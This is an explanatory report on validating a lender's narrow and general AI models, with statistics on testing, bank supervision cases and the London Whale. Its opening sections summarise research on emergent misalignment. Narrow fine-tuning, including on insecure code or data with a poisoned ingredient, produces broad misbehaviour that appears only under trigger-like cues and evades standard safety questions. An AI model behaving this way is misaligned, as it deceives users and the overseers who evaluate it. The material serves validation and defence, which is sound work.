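Most fine-tuning probably does not cause emergent misalignment. The largest comparison is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, which covers eight open models and 13 training sets known to produce the effect. They score each model by how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour the fine-tuning used up:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

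A model that misbehaved in 10% of answers before fine-tuning and 28% after it would score 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.2. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral-3-14B had also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers, scores stayed near zero.

This last result is the most reassuring for the lender, which would train its summariser on approved summaries. Its refusal letters are a greater worry. If past letters gave applicants tidy but false reasons, a model fine-tuned on them would learn from thousands of examples of subtle deception. Training a model to stop refusing certain questions may also be risky. Developers might, for example, do this if the base model refuses staff questions about how money laundering works. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues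 found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that removing refusals in one narrow area can also produce broad misalignment.

The amount of training seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, consistently became misaligned. Misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had learned most of the task, and stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model would have learned. However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong run that stayed better aligned and learned the task equally well. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, whereas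 Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. Small details of the data may explain some of these conflicts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

Adding ordinary training data is another apparent cure. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and five of six models showed negligible misalignment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such remedies can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when they added an instruction to reply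 as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Even training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect on prompts with programming cues.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior outside that task, and ordinary safety questions may not reveal the change. A validator should ask what was in the training data, test the model on unrelated subjects, and repeat some of those tests in the format of the training examples.

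### A test for out-of-scope behaviour

Before testing, the validator has to define what counts as a failure. The summariser's inventory row prohibits deciding compensation and answering customers, so doing either is a failure. The validator also has to decide how to treat other cases. For example, if asked for a poem about the sea, the summariser might reply that the customer would like a poem about the sea. The validator could reasonably pass this response because the summariser, though it hasn't refused, has only done its job.

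The requests should then vary in how far they are from the job and in how they are written.

| Requests | Examples for the complaints summariser | Reason to include them |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the task | Summarise this complaint and suggest compensation; reply to this customer; summarise a news article | Staff are most likely to try these, and harmful effects of fine-tuning tend to be strongest near the training data |
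| Far from the task | Write a poem; recommend shares to buy; say what you would do with unlimited power | A model may refuse only the kinds of request it met in training |
| In other forms | Any of these in Spanish or base-64; after a genuine complaint; inside a complaint; in the layout of the training examples; with the compensation policy pasted in | Limits that hold for plain requests can fail when the form changes or the user supplies missing knowledge |

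The experiments above support each row, except that none of them tested other human languages. The lender should include any language its customers use when writing to it.

The validator should run the same requests on the base model. If the base model also gives harmful answers, fine-tuning is not the cause. If only the summariser does, the developers need to look at their training data. It also helps to test the summariser both alone and inside the finished system, with its filters and permissions. If it fails alone but passes inside the system, the filters and permissions are keeping it narrow, and anyone who copies the model without them gets a model without those limits.

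With thousands of replies, software has to do most of the scoring, and it makes mistakes. Yunis and colleagues detected refusals by searching for words such as "cannot" and "sorry" at the start of a reply, and adjusted the method until it agreed with their own reading of a small sample. This method would misjudge the reply about the poem. Li and colleagues used a language model to score harmfulness, and on 200 replies its scores correlated with a human reader's at only about 0.6. A person should therefore read a random sample of the replies that the software passed as well as those it flagged.

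### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the summariser gives no out-of-scope answers in 3,000 trials. If the true rate of such answers is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If there are no failures, the validator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. A rate just under 0.1% could still matter. If users sent the summariser 40,000 out-of-scope requests a year, it might answer almost 40 of them.

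The figure also depends on how the validator chose the requests. If the 3,000 trials consist of 1,000 from each row of the table, the 0.1% limit applies to that mixture, and the limit for any one row is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. Nadaf treats several answers to one prompt as a single cluster because they tend to resemble each other. If the validator wrote 30 requests and ran each 100 times, the test might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would put the limit at about 10%. If the scoring software misses half of all failures, the 0.1% limit doubles to 0.2%.

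Running more trials doesn't help if the validator has left out a kind of request. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. In their test, the model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. A validator could have run 3,000 trials about road trips without finding the misaligned answers.

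If the summariser fails, its developers can add more varied refusals and test again, or the lender can put a filter in front of it. If neither works, validators should plan to validate the summariser as a general model with one approved use.

The lender's five fine-tuned models need 15,000 trials before approval, at 3,000 each, and 60,000 a year if the lender retrains them every quarter. Validators already know that a single general model has other abilities, so they test its restrictions instead. That takes 36,000 trials for 12 uses, and another 36,000 whenever the vendor releases a new version. Software can run either set, so the number of trials should not decide between the two plans. The narrow plan saves more work on the seven uses that produce a number, because a validator can usually confirm a formula's limits by reading its inputs and outputs. A general model would need the full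 3,000 trials for each of those seven uses.

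## Validating a narrow model and a general model, step by step

Suppose the lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year, of which 500 are fraudulent. It wants a model to score each application so that investigators can examine the suspicious ones before the lender pays out money. In the narrow plan, developers fit a classifier to past applications, each labelled fraudulent or genuine. In the general plan, software sends each application to a general model with the question "Is this application fraudulent?" and gets the probability of "yes".

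Some general models now give only answers of this kind. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions on any subject by giving probabilities, and never generates text. It is the main example here because researchers published many tests of it in autumn 2026. Its output also has the same form as the classifier's, which makes the comparison fair.

### Conceptual soundness

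The validator can inspect everything that went into the classifier, including the list of inputs, the past applications, the labels and the code. Sensitivity analysis can expose shortcuts, such as a score that depends heavily on the applicant's branch because investigators visited some branches more often and so found more fraud there. The developers can then remove that input and refit the classifier. Undetected frauds are harder to correct for because they are labelled as genuine applications, but investigating a random sample of applications that raised no suspicion would reveal some of them.

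Most of this evidence is unavailable for Jev. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) tested the model on patient records without access to its architecture or training procedure. The problem is similar for general models that write text. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of training data on the scale these models use. Its seven authors work at the bank Wells Fargo but give their own views. Instead of a data review, they propose reviewing published research on the model, recording why it was chosen, checking its instructions and settings, and comparing it with alternatives. These steps can show that the choice was reasonable, but they reveal little about how the model reaches an answer.

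Validators can learn more by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no". According to Antunes and colleagues, this changed about half of Jev's answers, compared with at most 6.5% for open models fine-tuned to make decisions. If the lender's staff wrote a question in which "yes" meant that an application was genuine, Jev might respond to the word and ignore that definition.

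Adding an option can also change the result. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every option added to a multiple-choice question shifted Jev's odds between the correct answer and its closest rival. So if the lender offered "fraudulent" and "genuine" and later added "needs more documents", the odds between the first two could change for the same application. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option solved the problem but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points.

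A validator with access to a model's architecture can sometimes rule out such faults. Antunes and colleagues designed their narrow model so that the order of the options cannot affect the answer. They proved this property, then tested it on 905 questions and found no changed answers. A small general language model changed its answer 41% of the time in the same test. However, the guarantee comes from the published design, which a general model could also use.

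### Outcomes analysis

Both plans need past applications that were not in the model's training data and whose outcomes the lender knows. The validator can use the same applications to test either model.

The overall error rate is a poor measure here, because a model that never raised an alert would be wrong about only 0.5% of applications. The validator instead needs to measure the share of genuine applications that trigger an alert and the share of frauds that don't. If 2% of genuine applications trigger an alert, investigators will receive 1,990 false alerts a year. If the model misses 20% of frauds, 100 will get through.

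Public test results, which a vendor may offer instead of testing on the lender's own cases, are a poor guide to how a model will perform on those cases. In Rafe and Das's tests, Jev correctly classified 91% of requests to a virtual assistant, 82% of online-banking queries and 60% of emotions in Reddit comments. Some of this variation reflects the difficulty of the tasks, since a classifier trained separately for each one scored 95%, 95% and 76%. The reliability of Jev's probabilities also varied. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Jev's average calibration error was 0.073 on the banking queries and 0.203 on the emotions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) warns that probabilities calibrated on one set of texts may not be calibrated on another, so the lender has to set its alert threshold using its own applications.

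Fraud is also so rare that Jev's scores would overstate its overall rate, a problem ordinary tests would miss. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites a finding by Rafe and Das that Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. The lowest score an application can get is therefore 1%, twice the lender's actual fraud rate. The lender could still use the scores to rank applications, although many would tie, but could not add them up to predict how many frauds to expect.

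Public results can also overstate how well a general model performs if it has trained on similar material. An open model called decider-2b identified emotions in one collection of posts 80% of the time, against 50% for Jev, but decider-2b's training data included other posts from the same collection. On the Reddit comments, which it had not trained on, its lead shrank to about one point. The lender's own applications are more relevant, and because they are private, they are also a better test.

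If the lender uses a general language model that writes its answers, the validator should also test the surrounding software. Rafe and Das's software could not read 160 of Qwen3.6-27B's 600 replies to virtual-assistant requests because the model had added a description to its chosen answer. Accepting those replies raised its measured accuracy from 68% to 91%. In a fraud system, an unreadable answer might let an application through without a score.

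### The monitoring plan

Before approval, the validator checks that there is a workable plan for monitoring the model in use. With the error rates above, the classifier would raise 1,990 false alerts and 400 correct ones a year, or about 199 a month. If alerts arise independently, the monthly count would rarely fall outside 157 to 241 by chance (three standard deviations either side of the average), so the plan can require an investigation when it does. It can also require comparing each input with its distribution in the training data, so that staff notice if, say, applicants' stated incomes suddenly rise.

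All of this would also work for the general model, except comparing inputs, because free text has no fixed list of them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a method for choosing test samples that could partly replace that comparison. Software converts each text into numbers and groups similar texts, and the lender could track the size of those groups from month to month.

The general model's plan also has to cover changes the vendor makes. Studies published in October 2026 used two versions of Jev, 1.13.0 and 1.14.0, and a threshold chosen on the first might not suit the second. The lender could keep a few hundred old applications and score them again every week with the same question. If the scores change, the vendor has changed something. This check would detect a change but not explain it, whereas the classifier's developers can look up what they altered.

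### Why 12 uses need about 36,000 labelled cases

To measure a 2% rate of false alerts to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence, the validator needs

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 3,000

genuine applications. The product 0.02 × 0.98 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, 0.005 is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations either side of the average that covers 95% of a normal distribution.

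The validator has to collect a separate sample of frauds to measure the share that is missed. If that share is about 20%, measuring it to within five points takes roughly 250 frauds, half the number the lender receives in a year. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain only about 15.

At 3,000 labelled cases for each use, the 12 uses need about 36,000 cases. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how many other jobs it does, so the total is the same for one general model and for 12 narrow ones. The total is rough because some uses can't be tested this way. A loss forecast, for example, produces too few results in a year.

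These cases take more work than the trials for out-of-scope behaviour because someone has to establish the right answer to each. Repayment records eventually supply the answers for default estimates, but people have to read the output of the five text uses. At ten minutes a case, 15,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

If the lender tested a general model once, on 3,000 cases drawn from all 12 uses, it would measure the average error rate accurately enough but could miss a high error rate in one use. An average of 2% could mean an error rate of 1% in 11 uses and 13% in the twelfth. With only 250 cases for each use, the validator would know a 2% rate to within about 1.7 points, which is too imprecise to be much help.

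The validator needs to do some work only once for a general model, such as reviewing the vendor's documents, reading the published research, and testing whether users' prompts can make the model ignore its restrictions or reveal confidential data. But the validator doesn't have to repeat all of this work for each of the 12 narrow models. The five text models share a base model, so part of the review carries over, and the seven numerical models can't reveal a document or follow an instruction hidden in an application.

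### What closer study of one model can add

The best argument for a single general model is that people can study it in more depth. If the lender has 1,200 hours a year to examine how its models work, it can spend 100 on each of 12 narrow models or all 1,200 on one general model.

Outsiders will also study the general model, whereas no one outside the lender is likely to test its fraud classifier. Rafe and Das compared their own tests with 17 earlier evaluations of Jev and similar models. They also describe a public leaderboard based on more than 120,000 requests to Jev and 70 open models. Outside studies found that Jev is sensitive to the names and number of options, a fault that the lender's own validators might never have thought to look for.

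Developers' evaluations add evidence, but they may miss problems that matter to a lender. Relins and Birks cite research in which language models passed standard tests for explicit bias but still associated race with crime on indirect tests. They also quote the UK's AI Safety Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet confidently assure that a system was safe.

Extra hours also help less on simple models. A validator may understand the default formula after 50 hours and learn little from another 50, whereas much of a general model might remain unexplained after 1,200. Validators can discover a new kind of failure through closer study, but the lender still needs labelled cases to measure how often it occurs in each use.

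### Narrow models and closed answers

Relins and Birks argue the opposite. They identify four concerns that AI governance frameworks share: accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. In their view, these concerns became manageable because building a narrow tool produced much of the evidence that a validator needs. An organisation can put a general model to a new use without doing that work.

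They therefore recommend a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the organisation has the data and expertise to build it. An organisation that chooses a general model should record why a narrow one would not be suitable. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for specific policing tasks.

Their argument combines two differences that don't always go together. A model can be narrow or general, and its answers can be closed or open-ended. The lender's plans include all four combinations.

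| | Closed answers | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Fraud classifier | Complaints summariser |
| General model | Jev scoring applications for fraud | General model drafting refusal letters |

The argument about accuracy, that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness, depends on the form of the answer. A summary from either a narrow or a general model can mislead even if every fact in it is right. But Jev's fraud answers are either right or wrong, so the validator can count how many are right.

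The same is true of much of their argument about accountability. An investigator who receives a fraud alert can add information the model lacked, for example by calling the applicant's employer. But someone who reviews a summary for omissions, even a summary written by a narrow model, has to read the original complaint, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Closed answers let a validator test for bias on a large scale by comparing error rates between groups of customers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev in six days. But if a validator finds a bias, the lender can change only what it asks Jev and what information it supplies. With its own classifier, the lender can also correct the training data.

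Closed answers help least with explainability. Relins and Birks worry that general models write plausible reasons that may have little to do with how they reached an answer. Jev avoids this by giving no reasons. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to rate bank customers' risk from a list of facts computed by ordinary code. An auditor can trace every fact, but the paper acknowledges that Jev's judgement of those facts remains unexplained. The validator could still change one fact at a time and see how the score changes, as with the classifier.

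The remaining problem, uncontrolled new uses, comes from generality itself. Closed answers don't prevent such uses, and Relins and Birks would still classify a fraud system built on Jev as general. That classification is sensible for controlling access, but it exaggerates how hard it is to measure errors in one approved use. Their preference for narrow tools is best supported for the lender's seven numerical uses, where a narrow model brings both closed answers and training data that a validator can inspect. It has less support for the five text uses, where a narrow model leaves the hardest problem unsolved.

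### Direct comparisons

Closed answers also make it possible to compare narrow and general models on the same cases. Rafe and Das trained a classifier for each of eight sets of questions, and the classifiers were more accurate than Jev on seven of them. On banking queries, which required choosing among 77 customer intentions, the classifier was right 95% of the time and Jev 82%. On the eighth set, about who held power in discussions between Wikipedia editors, both were right only about 60% of the time. The classifier was also better at recognising requests outside its job. Its confidence separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests with a score of 0.989, compared with 0.921 for Jev, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

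Yang and colleagues asked how much labelled data a narrow model needs to outperform a general one. They used synthetic data from Scotiabank on money-laundering risk and real loan records from two lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club. They measured the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a low-risk one, so 0.5 again means guessing. The table gives the results for logistic regression, the simple statistical method standard in credit scoring.

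| Labelled customers used in training | Money laundering | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.843 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| 1,000 | 0.895 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| 3,000 | 0.927 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| 10,000 | 0.942 | 0.698 | 0.664 |
| All available | 0.949 | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Jev, with no training labels | 0.923 | 0.628 | 0.651 |

With 300 labels, Jev was clearly ahead on every dataset. The best narrow model overtook it by a statistically clear margin at 3,000 labels for money laundering and Home Credit, and at 10,000 for Lending Club. TabPFN, which was pretrained on artificial tables, was the first to do so on money laundering and Lending Club. Models without pretraining needed 10,000 labels to reach that margin for money laundering, 3,000 for Home Credit and all 262,992 for Lending Club.

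These results probably understate how well a lender's own models could perform on credit, because Yang and colleagues left out the external credit scores that lenders normally use. The money-laundering labels were the bank's own ratings, not confirmed crimes, so that part of the study measures agreement with the bank. Jev also relied on code that calculated risk indicators from regulators' guidance, and on questions that experts wrote separately for each task. With Home Credit's raw records as input instead, Jev's score fell from 0.628 to 0.604. A validator would have to check the code and the questions as well as the model.

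The comparison weakens one of the main attractions of a general model, that it needs no labelled data. The lender can start using Jev without any, but needs about 3,000 labelled cases to validate it, which is close to the number at which narrow models began to overtake it. The narrow plan needs more labelled cases at the start, because the same cases can't both train a model and test it independently. But a lender that starts with the general model could later use its validation cases to train a narrow model, and collect new cases to test that model.

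The study by Antunes and colleagues gives less evidence on which plan is more accurate. They scored their narrow model by its agreement with the language model already in production, so their test could not show that the narrow model was better. The test does show how much a pretrained base can contribute. The narrow model started from mmBERT, a language model pretrained on many languages, and its 91% agreement was only one point higher than that of a simple word-counting method with no pretrained base. But on 11 rare types of legal document, the narrow model scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false positives, while the word-counting method scored 0.37.

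Rafe and Das's best classifier was also a fine-tuned version of a pretrained language model. The evidence therefore supports training a model for a specific job more than it supports building a small one from scratch. Ordinary statistical methods may be enough for the lender's fraud classifier, which reads a table of numbers and categories. If it has to read letters from applicants, a pretrained base model would probably help, but that model would need its own review.

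### Testing generated text

The lender's five text uses need different tests, because the validator can't simply count right and wrong answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe how a bank might validate a model that summarises customers' telephone calls. Validators run the same call through the model more than once, since the summary may differ each time. They score the summaries for completeness, relevance and correctness, and check for offensive language and invented facts. Financial figures need particular care, because a summary can correctly say that a balance fell but give the wrong amount. Validators also search for personal data such as card numbers, and try to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions.

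Most of this involves people reading summaries, which is expensive. Another model, the judge, can read each complaint with its summary and flag the summaries that seem faulty. Suppose that 2% of the summaries are faulty, and that the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it flags 18 faulty ones and 49 good ones. Counting every flagged summary as faulty would give an error rate of 6.7% instead of 2%.

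The validator can correct for the judge's mistakes if their frequency is known:

(share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate of false flags. If the judge actually flags 4% of good summaries and the validator assumes 5%, the estimate drops from 2% to about 0.8%. To measure the 5% rate to within half a point, people would have to read about 7,300 good summaries, which is more work than reading 3,000 summaries without a judge.

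It works better to use the judge to select which summaries people read. It would flag about 200 of the 3,000, and people could read all of those plus a random 500 that it passed. They would read 700 summaries instead of 3,000 and know the error rate to within roughly 0.6 points. Without the random 500, they couldn't find out what the judge misses.

A judge also suits some checks better than others. Rafe and Das summarise tests in which Jev acted as a judge and passed doubtful cases to a stronger model. Together, the two models kept nearly all of the stronger model's accuracy at a little over half the cost. But Jev fell further behind when it had to check several steps of reasoning. It might therefore be adequate for checking whether an amount in a summary appears in the complaint, but worse at checking whether the reasons in a refusal letter follow from the lending policy. In either plan,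 the judge is an additional use of AI, so it needs its own entry in the inventory.

### How the FDA clears one model for many conditions

Medical device regulation shows how a regulator can handle one model with several uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long authorised AI for one indication at a time, meaning one condition that the device may look for. Aidoc, for example, first obtained clearance for a tool that looked only for rib fractures. The tool was built on what the company calls its CARE1 foundation model (another term for a base model).

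On 7 January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc product that covers 11 indications. It examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for conditions such as appendicitis, bowel obstruction and liver injuries, and flags suspicious scans so that doctors can look at them sooner. Aidoc had to show that the product was as safe and effective as one already on the market, and for this comparison it used its own single-indication tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Both products are fine-tuned from a fixed base model. The new one is broader, but unlike a general model, it can't take on a twelfth condition from a written instruction.

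The evidence still had to cover each condition. Innolitics, a medical software firm, summarizes the clearance in *BriefCase-Triage*, which lists the criteria for diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. The device had to detect more than 80% of scans with the condition and correctly pass more than 80% of scans without it. It also had to score above 0.95 on the ranking measure that Yang and colleagues used. It detected 98.6% and passed 98.5%. The test used past scans from six US sites and, according to Innolitics, covered all 11 indications. Innolitics reports that a second Aidoc product, which the FDA reviewed for four conditions including a collapsed lung and shoulder fractures, also had separate criteria for each.

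Aidoc mainly saved procedural work by making one submission and one comparison with an existing device. Aidoc says a special FDA designation for its technology allowed the agency to review ten or more indications in parallel. The company also publicised averages for the 11 conditions. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* gives a mean detection rate of 97%. Ten conditions at 98.5% and one at 82% would produce the same mean, so a hospital that cares about one condition needs the result for that condition.

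Aidoc needed far fewer cases than the lender's 3,000 because it only had to show that its device scored above 80%, not measure a small error rate precisely. The confidence interval for the diverticulitis detection rate runs from 95.1% to 99.8%, which is consistent with a test on about 150 scans with the condition. The older tool for aortic dissection was tested on 509 scans in total, according to Innolitics.

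A low threshold is easier to accept for this kind of device because the device never removes a scan from the normal queue or moves one down, and a doctor still examines every image. The lender could take a similar approach to fraud alerts if investigators review each alert and its existing checks continue for every other application. But it would need the larger sample for a default estimate used to decide who gets a loan.

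## Staffing independent validation

Validation requires people who did not build the model, and a lender with 12 uses for AI will have only a few such people. A small team could check 12 narrow models quickly if serious faults were rare after approval. European supervisors have tested whether such faults are rare in narrow models that banks were already using.

### What the European Central Bank found in approved models

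Banks in the euro area can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold if a supervisor approves the models first. Each model has one defined job, such as estimating the probability that a small business will default. Between 2017 and 2019, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the area's largest banks, carried out 200 on-site investigations of approved models at 65 banks. The investigations were part of a project that ran from 2016 to 2021, and the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) gives the results.

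The investigators recorded over 5,800 findings (deficiencies that a bank had to correct), an average of about 29 per investigation. The ECB rated about 30% of the findings as severe, based on their effect on a bank's capital, finances or control of risk.

Estimates of loss given default did worst. Loss given default is the share of a loan that the lender loses when the borrower stops paying. If a borrower defaults owing $200,000 and the lender recovers $150,000 after costs, the loss given default is 25%. A lender multiplies this share by the probability of default and the amount owed to get the expected loss, so an error in the share matters as much as an error in the default formula. The share is also harder to estimate than the probability of default. A lender with 10,000 borrowers and a 3% default rate can use 10,000 outcomes a year to learn who defaults, but only about 300 to learn how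 much it loses, and it may wait years for the final recovery.

| What investigators examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, consumers and small businesses | 67% |
| Loss given default, consumers and small businesses | 95% |
| Both estimates, larger borrowers that seldom default | 96% |
| Value-at-risk method in market risk models | About 60% |

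Every investigation of consumer and small-business models found something wrong with how the bank had calculated losses on past defaults. The rest of the model depends on this calculation, and investigators could redo it from the bank's own records. A validator has no equivalent check on a general model whose vendor keeps the training data secret. Some of these severe findings therefore count in favour of narrow models, because people could find the faults and say exactly what to change.

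Even after severe findings, the ECB usually let banks keep using their models, but it restricted or adjusted many of them until the banks corrected the faults. It estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, or 12% of the amount that the reviewed models covered. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk, and a bank's minimum capital is a percentage of the total. At the basic minimum of 8%, the increase would require about €22 billion of extra capital.

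The €275 billion is only a rough measure of how wrong the models were. It includes the effect of model changes the ECB approved, not all of which corrected faults. It also leaves out the effect of the corrections the ECB ordered, which depends on how each bank chose to make them, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*.

The number of findings needs similar caution. The ECB acknowledged that some of them arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently, or because nobody had explained the rules clearly. Some models also fell short of draft rules that were not yet final. The ECB chose credit models that covered the most lending or seemed to perform poorly, so a typical credit model was probably in better condition. But selection can't explain the results for market risk, because the ECB reviewed nearly every approved model and still had severe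 findings on the value-at-risk method in about 60% of investigations.

The review shows that a model with a single job and an earlier approval can still be unsound. A lender that allows only a day or two to validate a model because it is narrow would probably miss much of what the ECB found. The review included no general models, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse.

The ECB could cover nearly all the market risk models, but there were too many credit models for a full review, even in a project that lasted over four years. Partly to deal with this, it wrote a common set of inspection methods and data requests that all the teams used. A lender with 12 narrow models can do the same. Once its validators have a procedure for checking default data, they can reuse much of it to check the models that forecast losses and rank overdue accounts.

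The other remedy is to have fewer models. The ECB expected the review to lead to some simplification of banks' "model landscapes", partly because new rules would end the use of certain models. In its FAQ, the ECB adds that because meeting the required standard takes so much investment, banks should reconsider which models they want to develop and which they could simplify. The ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) links its revised guide to further streamlining of credit models and announces a gradual increase in investigations that the ECB starts on its own initiative.

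This supports having fewer models, but only weakly supports using a general one. A bank can simplify by merging two similar default formulas or by returning to the standard risk weights that regulators set, and neither requires a general model. The revised guide may make a general model harder to justify for calculating capital. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the ECB expects models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity, as set out in a new section on machine learning.

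### The banks' own validators

Every bank in the review was supposed to have its own independent validators, and the ECB examined their work too. It used questionnaires, documents and short visits to assess how 55 banks managed their credit models. It recorded 639 departures from its reading of the rules, 88 of them about internal validation. It also found 45 outright breaches, 14 of them about validation, more than about any other subject.

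Banks often hadn't set up all the tests they needed, or the thresholds at which a test result would count as a failure. The gaps were mainly in back-testing, measuring how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, checking its stability over time and analysing overrides. In some banks the validators weren't properly independent. Some internal audit departments, which check the validators' work, had too few skilled people. Most banks' practices were adequate under the rules of the time but generally fell short of the standards about to replace those rules.

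Since then, the ECB has moved to rely more on banks' own staff. A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) describes a change planned for 1 October 2026. Banks could use a materially changed credit model shortly after submitting a complete application, without running the old and new versions in parallel while they waited for the ECB's review. The bank's internal control function would first have to confirm that the changed model complies with the rules. This would remove a long wait, but for a time the bank's own staff may be the only independent people who have checked the model.

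### A model approved under pressure

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies defaulting. People called these the "London Whale" trades because traders in London had taken positions large enough to disturb world credit markets. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes in detail how the bank approved a faulty risk model while the losses were growing.

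The traders worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which measured its risk with a value-at-risk model. A daily value-at-risk of $100 million at the 95% level means that, by the model's estimate, a portfolio will lose more than $100 million on about five days in every 100. On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its limit of $95 million. It also pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row.

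On 23 January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million instead of telling the traders to reduce their positions. The higher limit applied until the end of the month. By then they expected to have a new model, which staff predicted would cut the office's figure by 44%.

Patrick Hagan, the office's lead quantitative expert, had built the new model in about two months. He told the Senate investigators he had felt rushed. His supervisor was Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the credit trading and had already proposed changing several risk models to reduce the bank's capital requirement. That January, Martin-Artajo wrote to Hagan that they should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

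The bank's Model Review Group found that staff were entering data into spreadsheets by hand, a process it called "error prone". It asked for plans to correct this and other faults, but nobody set deadlines for the plans or completed them. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences. This time the reviewers did only limited back-testing and did not compare the two models' results. They approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first trading day it covered, the new model calculated the office's value-at-risk as $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model.

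One error in the spreadsheet made price movements look half as large as they were. According to Forensic Legibility, a website that cites JPMorgan's inquiry, a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, dividing the change of 4 by the average, 102, gives a movement of 3.9%, but dividing it by the sum, 204, gives 2.0%. The new model also used a different method from the old one, so this error may not explain the whole fall in value-at-risk. Hagan said he was very surprised when investigators told him the figure had halved.

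The halved figure gave the traders room to take more risk. Staff had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million when the new model came in, but the bank left it at $95 million. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model showed a value-at-risk of $68 million, within the limit, while the old one would have shown $192 million. The bank returned to the old model in May.

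This was a narrow model with a fault that someone could have caught by working through one example on paper. Being easy to check didn't help, because the reviewers had neither the time nor the standing to insist on the check. Of the three conditions for effective challenge in US guidance, the Model Review Group had competence, since it had spotted the risk of spreadsheet errors, but it lacked influence. JPMorgan's inquiry, which the Subcommittee quotes, found some evidence that pressure had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The bank had sent the OCC copies of emails about the new model, but the OCC asked no questions at the time.

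The ECB, by contrast, restricted or adjusted how the bank could use a model in 74% of the 253 decisions it issued or was preparing after its review. A restriction normally stayed until the bank had completed the related corrections, which had deadlines, mostly within 18 months. The lender could give its validators the same power. If they find a fault in the fraud classifier, they could approve it only for loans under $20,000 until the developers correct the fault. This would give the developers a reason to finish the work, which an undated plan doesn't.

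Either of the lender's plans could produce this kind of pressure. A validator who withholds approval from one of 12 narrow models delays one use and annoys one manager, while withholding approval from a single general model delays all 12 uses and gives 12 managers a reason to object. The lender can reduce the pressure by approving each use separately, but a fault in the general model could still delay every use.

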